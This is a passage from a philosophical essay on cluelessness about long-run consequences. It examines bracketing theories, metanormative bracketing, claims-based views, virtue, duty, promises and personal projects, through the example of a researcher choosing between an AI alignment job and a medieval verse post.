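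Nobody in the exchange showed that private study has side effects as large as those of founding a movement or publishing a method. DiGiovanni says the claim could be defeated for a specific pair of actions but puts a high burden of proof on anyone who tries. That burden seems too high here. A researcher who spends a month reading about how AI companies decide when to release a system, and tells nobody, has few of the specific routes to harm that DiGiovanni's argument repeatedly relies on for AI safety work. The remaining routes run mostly through the researcher's own later behaviour, which the study was meant to improve.

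DiGiovanni also recommends some learning. The June 2026 summary identifies which ways of examining the argument have "the highest value of information". If DiGiovanni is right about learning, this can't mean that examining the argument has better total consequences than ignoring it. The summary gives another reason to examine it, which is that being clear about why we do things is epistemically virtuous.

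## Look for grounds that do not need total consequences

A researcher who can't show that the alignment job has better total consequences may still have good reasons to take it. Some of these reasons are impartial but count only part of the consequences. Others, such as loyalty to people the researcher knows, involve no impartial comparison.

### Bracketing

Bracketing means setting aside the consequences one is clueless about and choosing on the rest. Jesse Clifton sketched an early version in *Reasons-based choice and cluelessness*. A donor deciding whether to pay for bednets can weigh the direct effects using good research, but has only conflicting considerations about the knock-on effects, so Clifton suggests giving those no weight. This differs from guessing that the knock-on effects cancel out, because a donor who discovers another small knock-on benefit can still give them no weight.

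Kollin, Clifton and colleagues (2025), in *Bracketing Cluelessness*, turned this idea into a formal theory, and Clifton (2025), in *Bracketing cluelessness*, gave a less technical account. To compare two actions, a person follows four steps:

1. Choose the units that benefits and harms belong to, such as persons or regions of space and time.
2. For each group of units, compare the actions' expected total value for that group alone. If no two allowed probability functions disagree about which action is better, the group is a bracket-set.
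3. Find the maximal bracket-sets, which are those that nobody can enlarge without causing disagreement.
4. Prefer an action if it is at least as good for every maximal bracket-set and better for at least one. If the maximal bracket-sets favour different actions, there is no ranking.

Kollin and colleagues apply this to the choice between the malaria charity and Make-A-Wish. In a slightly adjusted version of their example, saving a child from malaria is worth 10 and granting a wish is worth 1. Future generations get −100 if resources run out and 50 if they don't. The probability that resources run out is 0.3 if the donor chooses Make-A-Wish, but anything from 0.2 to 0.8 if the donor chooses the malaria charity. Make-A-Wish is therefore worth 6 in total and the malaria charity anything from −60 to 30, so maximality gives no ranking. For the two children alone, the malaria charity is better,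 by 10 to 1. Neither charity is clearly better for any group that includes future generations. The two children therefore form the only maximal bracket-set, and the donor should choose the malaria charity. Kollin and colleagues start the range at 0.3 instead of 0.2, but then the malaria charity would never be better for future generations than Make-A-Wish. The wish child and future generations would form a second maximal bracket-set, which favours Make-A-Wish, so there would be no ranking.

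This version is called top-down bracketing. Bottom-up bracketing considers each beneficiary separately, leaves out everyone for whom the comparison is unclear, and adds up the effects on the rest. Kollin and colleagues reject it because it can favour an action whose total is certain to be lower. Suppose action A gives Ann 1 unit and gives 10 units to either Bob or Cat, depending on an event whose probability is completely unknown. Action B gives Ann nothing and gives 20 units to whichever of Bob and Cat would get nothing under A. B's total is 20 and A's is 11, whatever happens. But it is unclear which action is better for Bob, and likewise for Cat, so bottom-up bracketing leaves them both out and favours A because it is better for Ann.

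*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026) defends this result and argues that altruistic reasons come from individual people. Ann has a complaint if we choose B, while neither Bob nor Cat has a clear complaint about either choice, so a larger total gives us no reason to override Ann's complaint.

Both versions can produce circular preferences, because people set aside different effects when they compare different pairs of actions. Kollin and colleagues respond by ruling out plans that imprecise consequentialism already forbids and applying bracketing to the plans that remain, which prevents money pumps. They admit that this approach may not handle information well. For example, a month of study might turn an unclear effect into a clear one, but the theory doesn't always imply that we should do the study, even when it seems worthwhile.

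Clifton presents bracketing as a theory in its own right, not as a rule of thumb for maximising total value. Kollin and colleagues add that bracketing can tell people which action to choose without implying that the action is better. A bracketed comparison could therefore give the researcher an impartial reason to choose the alignment post, and so help show that the post is preferable all things considered. The comparison wouldn't show that the post is c-preferable, because it doesn't compare total consequences.

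### The two posts, counting only people alive soon

Suppose the researcher is clueless about how the choice affects later generations, and compares the posts by their effects on people who will be alive in the next twenty years. Taking the alignment post instead of the verse post has three such effects, given here with invented numbers. Customers of companies that use the new tests meet fewer faults, a gain of 1 to 3 units. People in countries with weak computer security suffer more attacks because companies release systems sooner, a loss of 1 to 2 units. The verse students get a slightly worse teacher, a loss of 0.1 units. The sizes of these effects vary independently.

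The result depends on which units the researcher chooses.

| Units | Maximal bracket-sets | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive soon whom the AI work affects; students; later generations | Students | Verse post |
| Customers; people exposed to attacks; students; later generations | Customers with students; exposed people with students | No ranking |
| Customers; exposed people together with later generations; students | Customers with students | Alignment post |

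In the first row, the net effect of the AI work on people alive soon could range from −1 to 2, so the researcher sets it aside and bases the choice on the students' 0.1 units. In the second row, the researcher counts customers and exposed people separately, and their interests favour different posts. In the third, the researcher groups the exposed people with later generations, so only the people whom the work helps are left to outweigh the students.

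The third grouping looks contrived. The first is more natural than it may seem, at least for the largest dangers. An AI takeover would threaten customers and everyone else alike, so if nobody knows whether the alignment post makes a takeover more likely, the comparison is unclear for each person. Under bracketing by persons, the choice would then depend on minor matters such as the quality of teaching, unless a defender of the post has evidence that the work is good on balance for people alive soon. If the net effect were between 0.5 and 2 units, the post would come out ahead even under the first grouping.

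Kollin and colleagues think bracketing favours near-term causes over attempts to improve the far future. One reader of Clifton's post objected that AI might soon kill many of the people who receive bednets, so reducing the danger from AI can count as near-term work too. Another commenter answered that somebody would have to show that a specific project reduces this danger in expectation and does more good than the alternatives. The commenter doubted both, and expected the best work on animal welfare to do better.

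If only human lives count, the first condition seems harder to meet. About 8 billion people are alive, so lowering the chance that everyone dies by one in 100 million saves 80 lives in expectation. Suppose the researcher could instead take a well-paid job and give $50,000 a year for five years to a charity that saves one life for every $5,000. That would save 50 lives, so the alignment post would do better if it reliably saved 80. But if its effect could be anything from 20 lives lost to 80 lives saved, bracketing would favour the donations. Reliably saving more lives than the donations is a demanding standard for work whose possible harms, such as false reassurance, fall on the same people as its benefits.

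### The grouping objection

Donations to the malaria charity raise the same difficulty. A reader of one competition entry observed that the saved children will probably eat animals. If we put the children in one group and everyone else, including the animals, in another, we are clueless about the second group and the donation looks good. If we instead put the animals the children will eat in one group and everyone else, including the children, in another, the donation looks bad. The reader asked what makes the first grouping more legitimate than the second.

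One reply is that we should count only the effects for which we have good evidence. This excludes far-fetched stories, but it doesn't exclude the effects on animals. If we expect a child to survive for decades, then in many places we should also expect the child to eat meat.

Another reply is that persons are the natural units, because their lives go well or badly. But the researcher's choice affects which people will exist. Some people would have happy lives only if the researcher took the alignment post, and others only if the researcher took the verse post. The first belong to a group that favours the alignment post, and the second to a group that favours the verse post. These groups lead to conflicting maximal bracket-sets, so there is no ranking of the two posts.

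Regions of space and time avoid this problem. A region of the 25th century might contain a happy person whichever post the researcher takes, and the researcher has no idea which choice is better for that region, so the comparison leaves it out. But a region of space doesn't seem to matter morally. Clifton is open to the idea that regions are still the best available choice, and notes that theories about infinitely large worlds face a similar trade-off.

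*Impartial Partially* accepts that person-centred bracketing will sometimes give no ranking. If some people have a complaint against one action, others have a complaint against the alternative, and nobody can tell which complaints are stronger, an altruist shouldn't favour either action. This seems right, but it makes the theory less useful for choosing a career. In *Results Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, DiGiovanni praised the essay's method but doubted that the best-motivated forms of bracketing would guide action, because a donation to the malaria charity is good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

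DiGiovanni also suggested that the basic units might be moments in people's lives instead of whole lives. In a reader's example, an action gives you a snack today, leaves broken glass that will probably injure someone in 100 years, and has large effects on the future that could be good or bad. If we count whole lives, we may have to set the injured person aside, because the other effects could make that person's life better or worse overall. We would then choose the action because of the snack, which seems absurd. Counting moments keeps the injury in the comparison. Impartial Partially was sympathetic to this change, but added that duties against injuring people already rule the action out.

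### Metanormative bracketing

People can also bracket whole normative views, as DiGiovanni proposed in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025). Such a view combines a moral theory with principles for forming beliefs and making decisions. Impartial consequentialism with imprecise beliefs and maximality is one such view, and "follow your conscience" is another.

A popular way to combine several views is to average how strongly each favours an action, weighted by how much a person trusts that view. But if the person puts enough trust in a view that doesn't rank the actions, the average doesn't rank them either. Someone who uses this method and has a lot of confidence in a view that leaves them clueless would be unable to say whether they should kick a puppy.

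DiGiovanni's solution is to look for the largest groups of views whose combined verdict is clear. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the researcher gives a weight of 0.6 to impartial consequentialism, on which the alignment post's advantage runs from −2 to 3.5. They give 0.2 to a view about helping people in danger, on which the alignment post is ahead by 2, and 0.2 to a view about personal projects, on which the verse post is ahead by 1. Together, the last two views favour the alignment post by 0.2 × 2 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2. Adding impartial consequentialism gives a range from −1 to 2.3, which includes both negative and positive values, so the researcher sets consequentialism aside and takes the alignment post. If verse is the researcher's life's work and the view about projects favours it by 3, the sum of the last two views is −0.2 and the researcher takes the verse post.

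With more than two options, the researcher first compares them in pairs. One option dominates another if every maximal group of views favours the first over the second. The researcher rejects an option if some alternative dominates both that option and everything that option dominates. The researcher then scores each remaining option by adding up its smallest margins of victory over the others, counting defeats as negative. Suppose the alignment post beats the verse post by 0.2, the verse post beats a well-paid job with donations by 0.3, and the well-paid job beats the alignment post by 2. The scores are −1.8 for the alignment post, 0.1 for the verse post and 1.7 for the well-paid job, so the researcher should take the well-paid job. If the views' judgements have no common scale, the researcher can't calculate the scores and may choose any option that wasn't rejected.

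This method has its own problem with how moral views are grouped. Kuutti Lappalainen imagined an engineer who finds a dangerous design flaw and can either tell the press or report it internally. The engineer gives 60% weight to a slightly partial consequentialism and 40% to virtue ethics, and the method permits both actions. Suppose the engineer then splits consequentialism into an impartial part and a partial part, and virtue ethics into parts about honesty and loyalty. The method now permits only one of the actions, although the views have the same combined verdict as before.

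Metanormative bracketing can only support the claim that a post is preferable all things considered. It isn't an impartial comparison of consequences, although some of the views it combines may be. DiGiovanni thinks it probably favours near-term causes, because the reasons behind ordinary bracketing seem stronger than the reasons for trusting estimates about the far future. A career devoted to the far future may also sacrifice a lot of near-term good. But if a friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needs advice, giving it sacrifices little, so the method would require giving the advice that concern for the far future recommends. The researcher could therefore have good reason to help alignment researchers for an afternoon without having the same reason to join them for five years.

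### Reasons and claims

Two other entries in the 2026 competition tried to keep an impartial ground for action while rejecting the demand for total consequences.

*Start with Reasons, Not Global Welfare* begins with the reasons for and against a particular act. For a £1,000 donation to a malaria charity, the cost to the donor is a modest reason against, and the expected benefit to a child and the child's family is a strong reason in favour. The effect on animals the child may eat is a potentially very large reason against, but nobody can determine its size. The author accepts that the donor may remain clueless about the overall answer, but argues that the child's benefit is an impartial reason to donate whether or not anyone can add it to the donation's other effects.

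The researcher could make the same kind of list for the alignment post, with the chance of catching a dangerous system on one side and the risk of false reassurance on the other. There is some evidence for both, but the researcher would still need a way to choose. When a reader asked how to decide when the reasons can't be weighed, the author answered that some decisions will remain unresolved. A judge quoted in *Announcing cluelessness critiques competition* had asked for more than that. The judge said that any plausible moral view implies we should save two drowning children instead of one, all else equal, so a good proposal should explain how to count such benefits without making us clueless again.

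The other entry compares the claims of individuals. A being has a claim when its interest in its own welfare is at stake, but no being has a claim to be created. Creating happy beings may be good, but no amount of this good can outweigh a claim. The author compares strict limits on emissions with unchecked emissions that pay for creating a vast number of happy minds. The second policy might produce more good in total, but the author prefers the first because it spares people from grave harm.

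People in the far future still count under this proposal. The duty is to avoid imposing foreseeable catastrophic harm on whoever will be alive, so it applies even though our choices affect who those people are. The author offers this duty as an impartial ground for a c-preference, arguing that such a preference has to rest on consequences but not on all of them. By DiGiovanni's standard, the duty is a substitute for one.

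Many people will reject the proposal's implication that nobody would be wronged if everyone freely chose to have no more children and humanity died out peacefully. The proposal also leaves much of the uncertainty about alignment. A future under human control and a future under a rogue AI might both contain beings who suffer, and all of them would have claims. The author accepts this, and says that AI safety work must be shown to lower the risk of harm through mechanisms we understand.

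Even if it could, the duty wouldn't clearly require the researcher to take the alignment post. A company that releases a dangerous system imposes a risk on other people, but someone who studies medieval verse doesn't. The proposal is therefore a stronger argument against reckless AI development than against studying verse.

### Virtue, duty and care

If none of these impartial grounds succeeds, the researcher might still think that a good person tries to help when others are in danger. Magnus Vinding gives the example of a stranger in torment who urgently needs help. We would be right to help even if we couldn't say whether this reduced suffering overall.

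DiGiovanni shares this intuition in some cases and examines it in *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*. For DiGiovanni, the intuition survives reflection only under three conditions. The people or animals we want to help must form a natural category, not one chosen to get the desired answer. We must have good reason to expect to help them overall. And we must not expect to greatly affect others whose fate is just as foreseeable when it is unclear whether we would help or harm them.

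Research on killing farmed invertebrates more humanely seems to meet these conditions, since it is unlikely to harm other animals much in the near term. Campaigns for veganism do less well because they may affect large numbers of wild animals. DiGiovanni thinks existing efforts to prevent human extinction do not meet the conditions, because nobody can justifiably expect them to make extinction less likely. DiGiovanni also finds it "suspiciously convenient" if people lose their original reason for such work and then find another that supports exactly the same work.

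A defender could answer that trying to help is virtuous whatever the result. That is partly right, since we admire a rescuer who fails, but we admire them less if they never checked whether the rope would hold. The virtue of trying to help therefore best supports choosing the alignment post if the researcher looks for evidence of harm and is willing to leave if they find it.

The researcher may also have a duty not to ignore a danger they could do something about. This duty is strongest when the person can clearly help and nobody else will. In the running example, the runner-up for the post would complete nine tenths of the same research, so the researcher is more like one of several good swimmers near a drowning child than the only one. The duty is stronger if the post would otherwise stay empty, but the researcher still needs some reason to think that the work helps.

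Care for particular people doesn't depend on impartiality. To DiGiovanni, favouring strangers because they are nearby seems arbitrary if suffering is equally bad everywhere, but a relationship with a friend or relative is itself a reason to favour them. DiGiovanni also feels strongly that one should spare a loved one pointless pain, even though one is probably clueless about how this will affect the loved one's life as a whole.

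Caring about family is a good reason to help them, but for most people it is a weak reason to choose the alignment post. If the post lowers everyone's chance of dying in an AI disaster by one in 100 million, it lowers the risk to the researcher's mother by only that much. Fitting a smoke alarm in her kitchen would probably protect her more, and so might living close enough to visit.

### The case for staying with verse

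Some people believe that knowledge is worth having for its own sake. A scholar who works out how a forgotten verse form sounded lets us hear old poems as their first audiences did, and this may be worthwhile even if it leads to nothing else. Cluelessness about long-run effects doesn't weaken this reason for doing research, because the reason doesn't depend on those effects.

But the researcher should judge this reason by the same standard as the benefits of alignment work. If another capable scholar would take the verse post and make most of the same discoveries, the researcher's choice adds only the remaining ones. The reason is much stronger if the manuscripts are decaying and the researcher is one of the few people who can read their dialect.

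A personal project is different because nobody else can complete it for the researcher. Suppose the researcher has spent fifteen years on an edition of a poet's work. A colleague could finish the edition and might serve readers just as well, but the researcher would still have abandoned a project that gave shape to their life.

It is less clear what such a project can justify. Tucker (2021), in *Weighing Reasons Against*, distinguishes a reason's power to make an action permissible from its power to make the alternative impermissible. The edition may give the researcher a reason to stay that has much of the first power and little of the second. If so, both staying and leaving are permissible, and the alignment post could still be preferable all things considered. To reverse that judgement, the project must count in favour of staying, not just make it permissible.

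Promises are grounds that do not need total consequences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons*, Sarah has promised to visit her mother but would find it more restful to stay at home. If she is only a little tired, the promise outweighs her reason to stay home. The researcher may have promised to supervise two doctoral students who can't easily find anyone else with the right expertise, or to write half of a book with a colleague whose job depends on the book. These people have planned their lives around the promise.

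A person's talents can be a reason to take either post. Someone who is brilliant at reading medieval manuscripts but bad at programming may do worse alignment research than the runner-up for the alignment post would. In that case, taking the alignment post would reduce even the near-term benefits that were supposed to justify it.

None of these reasons makes the verse post c-preferable. But they can make it preferable all things considered when the case for alignment rests on a general wish to help, a capable runner-up is ready to take the alignment post, and the researcher would have to break serious promises to take it. If the students will graduate next summer and the non-profit is willing to wait, those promises matter much less. If the non-profit also has no other candidate, and its earlier tests have led companies to fix faults that were hurting people, the researcher has a good reason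 to take the alignment post even if they would rather finish the edition.
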